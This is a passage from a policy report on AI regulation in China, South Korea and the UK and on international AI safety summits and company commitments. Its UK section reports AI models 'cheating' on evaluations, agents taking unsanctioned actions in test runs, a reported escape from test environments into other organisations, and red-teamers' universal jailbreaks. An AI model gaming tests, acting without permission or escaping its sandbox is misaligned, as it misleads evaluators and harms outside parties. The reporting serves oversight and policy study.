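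The CAC enforces its rules mostly through campaigns. In June 2025 it reported that, in the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI, it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and acted against about 3,700 accounts. Its targets included unfiled services, tools for undressing people in photographs, and face or voice cloning without consent. "Dealt with" can mean anything from a warning to removal, so these totals are a better measure of the campaign's scale than of the severity of the penalties.

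The generative AI measures set no fines of their own but refer to China's cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws. The privacy law allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual turnover. Where those laws don't apply, the authorities can issue a warning, order a correction and, if the company refuses, suspend the service.

### Severe risks in Chinese rules and frameworks

Almost everything described so far concerns content, public opinion or consumer protection. The 2024 security requirements do advise providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. But none of the 31 risks in the required tests is about these capabilities, and the document sets no pass mark for them. A model could therefore meet every numerical requirement and still be good at breaking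 into computer networks.

China addresses severe risks mainly through voluntary documents:

- The cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. The second version, a year later, covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and recommends safeguards such as emergency shutdown.
- In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments under an industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to test their models adversarially before release.
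- In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It uses "red lines" for outcomes that a developer must never allow and "yellow lines" for early warning signs, in areas that include cyberattack, biological misuse and loss of control.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes from a Chinese-led group with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers set thresholds in advance, test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and have a way to shut the system down. It also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report states that its contributors do not speak for any institution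 or country. It is good evidence that Chinese experts take loss of control seriously, but not of what the Cyberspace Administration of China will require of developers.

This gap matters more because Chinese models are close behind American ones. Prabhakar and colleagues cite mid-2026 assessments that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models. A dangerous capability that appears in an American laboratory may therefore reach a Chinese one within a year.

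### How much leverage the filing system gives the state

The Chinese state has leverage over developers. It can block a product before its release, whereas the EU's AI Office sent its first requests to companies whose models were already on sale. Under the 2023 measures, officials inspecting a provider can also require it to explain the source and amount of its training data and how its algorithms work. Action against one model can affect many products at once, because hundreds of registered apps depend on filed models. The CAC could probably add tests of hacking or biological knowledge to its standard without a new law or agency, which few other governments could do.

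The CAC's filing rules probably do little to reduce severe risks at present. They apply to public services, so a laboratory can train a powerful model and run it as an agent on internal systems without filing. The EU's research exemption creates a similar problem. Several leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights (parameters), so anyone can run a copy. Rules about services in China have little effect on someone who downloads the weights abroad.

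China has built a strong system for checking AI models, but so far the state mostly uses it to control content. Some of that work is also useful for safety, since a developer that can reliably stop its model from discussing a banned subject can use similar methods to stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent. But judging whether an answer is politically acceptable takes very different skills from finding out whether an AI agent can take over a network. Testing for that needs specialist testers and realistic practice systems, and China's current standard requires neither.

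### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act promotes and regulates the AI industry, and the Ministry of Science and ICT is in charge of both. The act sets separate duties for high-impact AI, generative AI and very large models.

*High-impact AI* means systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Seoul Shinmun (2026) reports that the act lists ten areas, including healthcare, nuclear power, criminal investigation, hiring, loans and education. A company decides for itself whether its system qualifies and can ask the ministry to confirm. If the system qualifies, the company must tell users about the AI, manage its risks, protect users and provide for human supervision.

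The main duty for generative AI is transparency. Companies must tell users in advance that a product runs on AI and label what it generates, with clearer labels for realistic fakes. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026) explains that these duties also apply to a shop that builds another company's language model into its customer-service chatbot. An employer is not a regulated business merely because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents.

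The third group comes closest to frontier safety. Article 32 covers "high-performance" AI and requires the developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can fall under both this article and the high-impact rules.

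When the act took effect in January, officials said that no model in Korea or abroad belonged in this category. That was debatable even then, because the research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the act's compute threshold, to train Grok 4, which was released in 2025. But under the act's enforcement decree, a model belongs in the category only if it also uses the most advanced technology and poses a broad and serious risk to life, safety or basic rights, so the ministry can still decide that a model above the threshold doesn't count. Developers have trained more powerful models since January, so it will become harder to argue that the category is empty.

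Some members of parliament think South Korea's AI Basic Act is too weak on safety. In August 2026, Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. They argued that the current law has no adequate safety system for such models, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. An earlier bill would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance. Both were among nine amendment bills that members filed in about six weeks.

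### Foreign companies, fines and the grace period

The act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, so the ministry needs someone in Korea to deal with. A foreign company without a Korean address or office must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four conditions, which 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, sets out:

- annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million);
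- annual revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won;
- an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year;
- an earlier fine for ignoring an order under the act.

The company's local representative sends the ministry the safety results for high-performance models and helps keep the documents on high-impact systems accurate. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the breach legally counts as the company's own. In September 2025 the ministry expected the requirement to appoint a representative to apply to companies such as OpenAI and Google, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

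The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. Accounts differ on what triggers it. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* describes fines only for companies that ignore a corrective order. The law firm Cooley (2026) also lists failing to tell users about AI and failing to appoint a representative as offences in themselves. Cooley's list fits the enforcement decree better, since the decree sets a flat fine of 20 million won for having no representative, even for a first offence. However, a developer that neglects its safety duties under Article 32 would normally be fined only if it disobeyed a corrective order.

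South Korea's AI Basic Act caps fines at 30 million won, a tiny sum for a frontier developer. In June 2026 the country's privacy regulator fined the online retailer Coupang 624.6 billion won over a data leak, about 20,000 times that cap, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea raises data breach fines to 10% of revenue*. The government has since raised the ceiling for the worst privacy breaches to 10% of revenue, so the low AI fines look like a deliberate choice. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which is a stronger power, but a company that defied the order would face the same cap under the act.

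Even these powers are mostly on hold. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for investigations, corrective orders and fines, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The US government's International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. As of early December 2026, no fine or corrective order under the act appears to be public, and there is little reason to expect one before late January.

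So far the ministry has mainly given advice. Its support desk had received 461 online questions by September, 212 of them about transparency, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Seoul Shinmun reports only about ten requests to confirm whether a system was high-impact. Few companies may have such systems, or companies may prefer not to ask because the answer might bring new duties. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that in November a lawyer, Kang Ji-won, said it was still unclear who owed which duties, and that victims lacked a proper route to compensation when an AI system acting on its own caused an accident.

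Planned spending is another sign of the government's priorities. The ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, according to figures that a member of parliament obtained and 박 (2026) published in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon has said that Korea is in no position to slow AI development. But there are some signs of wider concern. According to 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*, the national AI strategy committee set up a task force on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) on 6 November, which is due to propose ten measures by June 2027.

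### Two kinds of binding law

China's rules protect the state's control over information as well as consumers, and they have force because a company needs the filing to do business. South Korea's act is closer to the EU's in what it covers, including hiring, medical care and the safety of the largest models. But the Korean ministry learns about most systems only if their makers choose to consult it, and the largest fine it can impose would be insignificant to a large company.

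South Korean law requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of the largest AI models, but officials initially said that no models were covered. China's regulator reviews many models and can stop a launch, but its required tests don't measure the capabilities that would create severe risks. A Korean developer above the compute threshold would have to send the government a risk assessment that China's filing standard doesn't require. A Chinese developer that fails to satisfy its regulator loses far more commercially than a Korean developer would.

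South Korea's approach may become stricter in 2027. The ministry is revising its guidance on high-impact AI and aims to finish in January, or by the middle of the year at the latest. The grace period for fines could end on 22 January. If the guidance is late and the ministry doesn't extend the grace period, companies will face their first fines while officials are still rewriting the criteria.

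## How does the United Kingdom test AI models without a law?

The UK's AI Security Institute tests many of the most capable frontier models because their developers agree to it. British law does not require developers to show their models to anyone before release. The tests have given Britain some of the best public evidence on what frontier models can do. But the institute has no legal remedy if a developer, or the developer's own government, withholds a model, as happened in September 2026.

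### From taskforce to security institute

The government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023, with £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit that November. *Our First Year*, an account of the institute by Ilott, then its director, and Leung, then its chief technology officer, begins with the conclusion world leaders reached at the summit, that powerful AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

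When the institute took its present name on 14 February 2025, ministers also narrowed its public remit. They told it to concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A model that discriminates against job applicants is therefore mostly left to other regulators, none of which has a comparable team of testers.

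The AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, according to a written statement to Parliament by AI minister Kanishka Narayan (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). That is more than twice as many people as the EU's AI Office had working on safety.

After promising the institute the £120 million in October, the government added £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing and several other purposes, including cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street. The institute's share of the £500 million is therefore unclear.

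### How the institute tests a model

Under voluntary agreements, developers give the institute access to their models before release. In its first published exercise, in April 2024, the institute tested models that were already public. The tests covered four areas: cyberattack, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous action. Its later work has covered mostly the same areas.

To find out what a model can do, testers start with questions that have known answers and move on to practical tasks. A cyber task might ask the model to find and exploit a weakness in a program built for the test. The AI Security Institute runs many of these tests on Inspect, its own software, which it made free for anyone to use in 2024. Inspect lets a tester give the model tools, hold long conversations with it and have another model mark the answers. Open access to Inspect makes it easier for other researchers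 to check the institute's methods.

Safeguards need adversarial testing instead, by specialists called red-teamers. They look especially for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, and record how long it takes to find one. Testers have to read the two kinds of result together, because a model that could explain how to make a dangerous pathogen may be tolerable if it reliably refuses to help, and weak safeguards matter less if the model contains no information an attacker could use. Testers therefore learn more when the developer also gives them a version with some safeguards switched off.

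Capable models have made test scores less trustworthy. The institute has studied what it calls "cheating", in which a model goes outside its task or breaks the testers' rules. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports the institute's view that cheating could become harder to detect as models improve. A model that finds the answer key may look more skilled than it is. More worryingly, testers who miss the cheating also miss a sign that the model ignores instructions.

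### What the tests have found

In December 2025 the institute pooled two years of results, from more than 30 systems, in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the main findings:

- Models completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023. One model also completed an expert-level task for the first time.
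- They finished hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% two years earlier.
- They outscored PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, and helped non-experts do laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

Safeguards improved too. Red-teamers needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, in another released six months later. That is real progress, but a skilled attacker could still do this in one long working day. The institute found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection varied between companies.

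These results soon became outdated. The institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro.

The institute also uses *cyber ranges*, practice networks in which a model has to chain many steps together as a real intruder would. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later succeeded in 2 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the models. The practice network had no defenders trying to remove the intruder, so the results are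 much better evidence about poorly defended networks than about well-defended ones.

In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had taken 19 actions without permission, spread across 10 of 122 test runs. The rate would probably differ with other tasks or instructions, so it doesn't predict how often agents will do this in everyday use. Still, when the government launched the trends report eight months earlier, it wrote that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links the institute's work on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" to Claude Mythos 5, and notes that the work followed Anthropic's admission that its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations.

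### What follows a bad result

If testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer, brief ministers or publish their findings, but they cannot order a fix, delay a release or fine anyone. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

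Publishing its findings lets the institute put some pressure on a company, but a developer that dislikes a report can stop handing over models. This gives the institute an incentive to soften its findings, which a regulator with a legal right of access would not have. No public evidence shows that the institute has done so.

The government claims that the institute has helped companies find and fix weaknesses before release, but its announcement of the trends report names no company or model. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of them led to fixes. Anthropic wrote at about the same time that the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak serious enough to make it restructure part of its safeguards. Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, but their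 accounts are more believable than general praise because they admit flaws in their own products in fairly specific detail.

That is reasonable evidence that the institute helps companies repair safeguards they already wanted to work. There appears to be no public case of a developer cancelling or postponing a release because of the institute's findings, though it may have happened privately. There is no public evidence on whether voluntary testing works in the hardest cases, where a repair would be expensive or a delay would help a competitor.

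The institute's influence on ministers is easier to see. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the Prime Minister about AI that helps to build its own successors, and the institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee that same day, announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for international guardrails. The directors warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They described themselves as highly uncertain. Neither the institute nor Burnham had the legal power to make a developer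 act on these concerns.

### The dispute over access in autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute, the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro. Both sides confirmed this, but neither Anthropic nor Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, fully explained it. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as available only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee by letter that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Financial Times reported that British officials feared a "wider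 protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

A possible explanation appeared later that month. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. It cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior American official. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official said the White House wanted time to make American systems secure before partners received the models. The official also called this the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic declined to comment, while OpenAI and the White House did not immediately respond. No one had confirmed the request on the record, but the report is fairly credible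 because an official was willing to defend it.

Some coverage went beyond this. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* began by reporting that the institute would not get access to the companies' new models, then Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, by contrast, had described a wait until the American tests were over. Mint wrote that Anthropic had apparently complied, but its example, Mythos 5.1, had come out three weeks before Politico's report. Infosecurity Magazine later wrote that the Trump administration had blocked access for every testing body outside the United States. British ministers never confirmed anything so broad.

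On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed press reports that the White House had reversed its ban. Narayan announced the next day that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he credited conversations with the Americans but did not list the other models. Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, so the announcement showed that the institute had at least one leading new American model, but not whether it had received Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

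Narayan warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how long such an outcome would last. An informal request from another government was apparently enough to put the institute's main source of evidence in doubt, and diplomacy apparently restored it within weeks.

A British law might not have prevented this. If Parliament copied the EU and applied its rules to models on the domestic market, they might not cover Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not made that model available in Britain. A British demand for access could also conflict with American export controls, as an EU one could. A legal duty would help most when a company sells a model in Britain and Washington requests but does not require a delay in giving testers access. The company could then reply that British law required it to let them in.

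### The AI bill that never came

The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants much stricter rules, recalls that technology secretary Peter Kyle said Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, and that the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. Neither has happened. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that by autumn 2026 members of the House of Lords were complaining that Keir Starmer's government had never delivered the promised law. Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July, had not introduced one either. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) says the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

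Researchers had criticised the voluntary approach early on. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the AI Safety Institute's work did not provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for statutory powers to replace voluntary access, and for the AI Safety Institute to work with sector regulators and test AI in the settings where people would use it. Testing a model alone may reveal little about how hospital staff, for example, will rely on it.

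Two parliamentary committees have since reached similar conclusions. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator with enforcement powers. It found that existing laws focus on the users of AI rather than its designers, and that regulators lack the power to test systems before release, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. The committee's main concerns were privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. It proposed heavier duties for riskier systems and a ban on some uses, which would bring British law closer to the EU's.

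The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report focused on frontier developers. Companies told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including no agreed definition of unacceptable risk, no duty to report incidents and no power to stop a release. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. A new regulator could then demand independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause risky training and testing, block a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee's proposed safeguards would also apply during development, which would avoid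 the doubt about how the EU's AI Act treats internal testing.

Campaigners and MPs disagree about who should hold the powers. ControlAI proposed in 2025 that the institute should become the regulator. The committee wants a separate body, with the institute supplying technical evidence and ministers deciding how much risk the country should accept. A combined body would give the powers to the people who understand the models. But developers may tell testers less if the testers can also punish them, and much of what the institute knows comes from conversations that no law could compel. Separation protects those conversations, but a second organisation would then have to recruit scarce experts.

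Neither arrangement would solve the problem of Britain's limited authority over foreign models. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction, and that many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so nobody can recall them after release.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, went further and presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, on 8 September. The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, and allow the state to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources someone could use to build it.

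The bill defines superintelligence by its effects. A system would qualify if it could seriously damage national security because it could neutralise, evade or subvert the authorities responsible for controlling it. This definition avoids a debate about how intelligent a machine has to be and targets the danger that worries the bill's supporters. But a developer might not know it had built such a system until testing was well advanced, so how well the ban worked in practice would depend on the rules for precursors.

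More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It left room for narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Private members' bills, which come from individual MPs rather than the government, very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

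The bill was due for its second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November. MPs probably did not debate it that day, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI systems. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led the 19 November debate and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. As a backbench debate, it could put pressure on ministers but could not change the law.

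*Alex Sobel's amendment* to the government-backed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposed "last-resort powers" for ministers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The government rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq. One objection is that British ministers can't switch off a model running abroad, so the power would need international agreement to be fully effective. It could still stop a dangerous agent running on computers in Britain, which may be reason enough to have it.

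### What ministers are willing to legislate

Ministers have neither committed to a law nor ruled one out. In a letter to the business committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. He promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said the government would consider how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

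Nuala Polo, who leads the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on UK policy, criticised the announcement in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even a duty to report incidents was only under consideration and might apply to the victims of an incident rather than the AI companies.

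Polo had good grounds for that last point. The bill mainly regulates operators of essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. All of these organisations would have to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have a clear duty to report it, but the developer might not. The government tabled its AI amendment a week after Polo's criticism. The amendment may narrow this gap, depending on how far its disputed powers reach.

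In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) used history to argue for putting expertise before legislation. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with only four inspectors at first. He is right that a law without capable officials is weak, and the EU's shortage of testers supports him. But the 1833 act also let inspectors enter a mill without the owner's permission, while the AI Security Institute, which has far more than four experts, still has to ask developers for access.

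## What have international summits and voluntary company commitments delivered?

The British institute's access to unreleased models goes back to a promise AI companies made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Governments have held three more summits since then, and companies have signed several sets of commitments. The first two summits produced the most useful results, before hosts turned to investment and wider access to AI. Companies have kept many of their promises, mostly those that were easy to keep or help sell a product. They have been much less reliable about promises that would slow them down or let outsiders check their work.

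### Four summits

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley declaration, which placed no duties on anyone. The summit's practical results mattered more. Some AI companies agreed to give Britain's new institute access to their models before release, and the countries agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and has since turned it into a series. The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February.

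At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises. Each company would assess its models' risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and explain what it would do when a model reached them. If it could not keep the risk below them, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies also promised to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, due in France in early 2025.

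The pledge is demanding for a voluntary commitment, but each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody set up a body to decide whether a model had crossed them.

The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 replaced "safety" with "action" in its name. Spending plans, including a French one worth €109 billion, took up much of the programme, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, the third declaration in the summit series, for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation", while officials from Britain, which had started the series to discuss dangerous AI, thought the text did too little on security.

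A year later in New Delhi, about 91 countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. CEPA attributes this broad support to the declaration's weak requirements. The text creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability, and does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The outcome confirms Chatham House's early warning about agreements loose enough for everyone to join. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that.

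The subject probably changed partly because of who takes part. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. To get 91 signatures, a summit host has to offer something to governments that mainly worry about being left behind.

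The summits now compete with UN and Chinese initiatives. The UN has a 40-member scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, and will hold a second dialogue in New York in May 2027. China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the founding agreement. None of these bodies places duties on developers.

### The institutes' network and the Hiroshima reports

In Seoul, ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their AI safety institutes, according to *The Seoul Declaration And Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name, as Britain's institute has also done.

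The network's most concrete work has been joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results. The first exercise, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had already published. A second tested models in ten languages, including Japanese, Malay and Telugu, because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattack and leaks of sensitive information. Much of the value of these exercises is in developing a shared method, because small differences in setup can change a model's score. A regulator would struggle to defend a measurement in court if the institutes couldn't agree on it.

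Membership in the network does not give an institute the right to see another country's models. Britain and the United States were both founding members, but Britain still needed diplomacy to settle the access dispute of September 2026.

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed a separate code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima AI Process. A reporting framework followed in February 2025. Companies fill in a long questionnaire on seven areas, such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes the answers in full.

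The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme AI risks, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave substantive answers under the G7 framework, while Meta, xAI and Mistral submitted nothing, although all three are based in G7 countries. The reports make companies easier to compare, but each company reports on itself, and one that doesn't take part faces no penalty except perhaps some lost goodwill. G7 governments updated the framework in May 2026, but the texts from their leaders' summit a month later did not mention it, according to Tanner and colleagues.

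Most of these arrangements still operate in some form:

| Output | Origin | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Bletchley, 2023 | Continues in Britain when companies agree |
| International AI Safety Report | Bletchley, 2023 | Continues; latest edition February 2026 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul, 2024 | Many signatories publish and revise frameworks; some never published one |
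| Network of institutes | Seoul, 2024 | Continues under a new name |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | G7, 2025 | Continues; revised May 2026 |
| Summit declarations | Paris, 2025; New Delhi, 2026 | Statements of principle, with no duties on developers |

### Grading the White House commitments

The best study of whether companies keep their commitments examines an earlier set, which the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies to make in July 2023. The eight commitments covered safety testing, information sharing, protection of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, watermarking, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on large social problems. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

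In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every item independently. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

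The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The average hides a large difference between promises:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
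| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real authority or resources | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company describes what its model can do, which it would do anyway to sell the model. Every company also counted as having joined a forum, because membership of a US government consortium was enough. Companies did far worse on promises that required them to tell a government something it didn't already know.

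Of the eight commitments, protecting model weights had the lowest average score. This is one of the more important commitments for limiting severe risks, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The 17% figure must be correct, because no company scored above two-thirds, and with eleven zeros the average could not exceed about 21%.

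Companies scored highest on watermarking, averaging 92%, but this average is inflated because half of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The other eight averaged 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise. It does not prove that the company broke it. A company may protect its model weights well but prefer not to explain how. The companies also never promised to publish proof, except in the commitment on public reporting. Some promises were too vague for a company to break. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

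A bigger limitation is that the scores can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were a better fit for the commitments. If so, the White House mostly got companies to promise what they were already doing. It also set up no way to check whether they kept their promises. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success and require companies to report their progress, for example after six months.

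### What the Seoul frameworks say

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the twenty had not done so by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. They included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 01.AI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also counts twelve published frameworks, though its count is undated. A 40% failure rate is poor, because publishing a document takes little effort.

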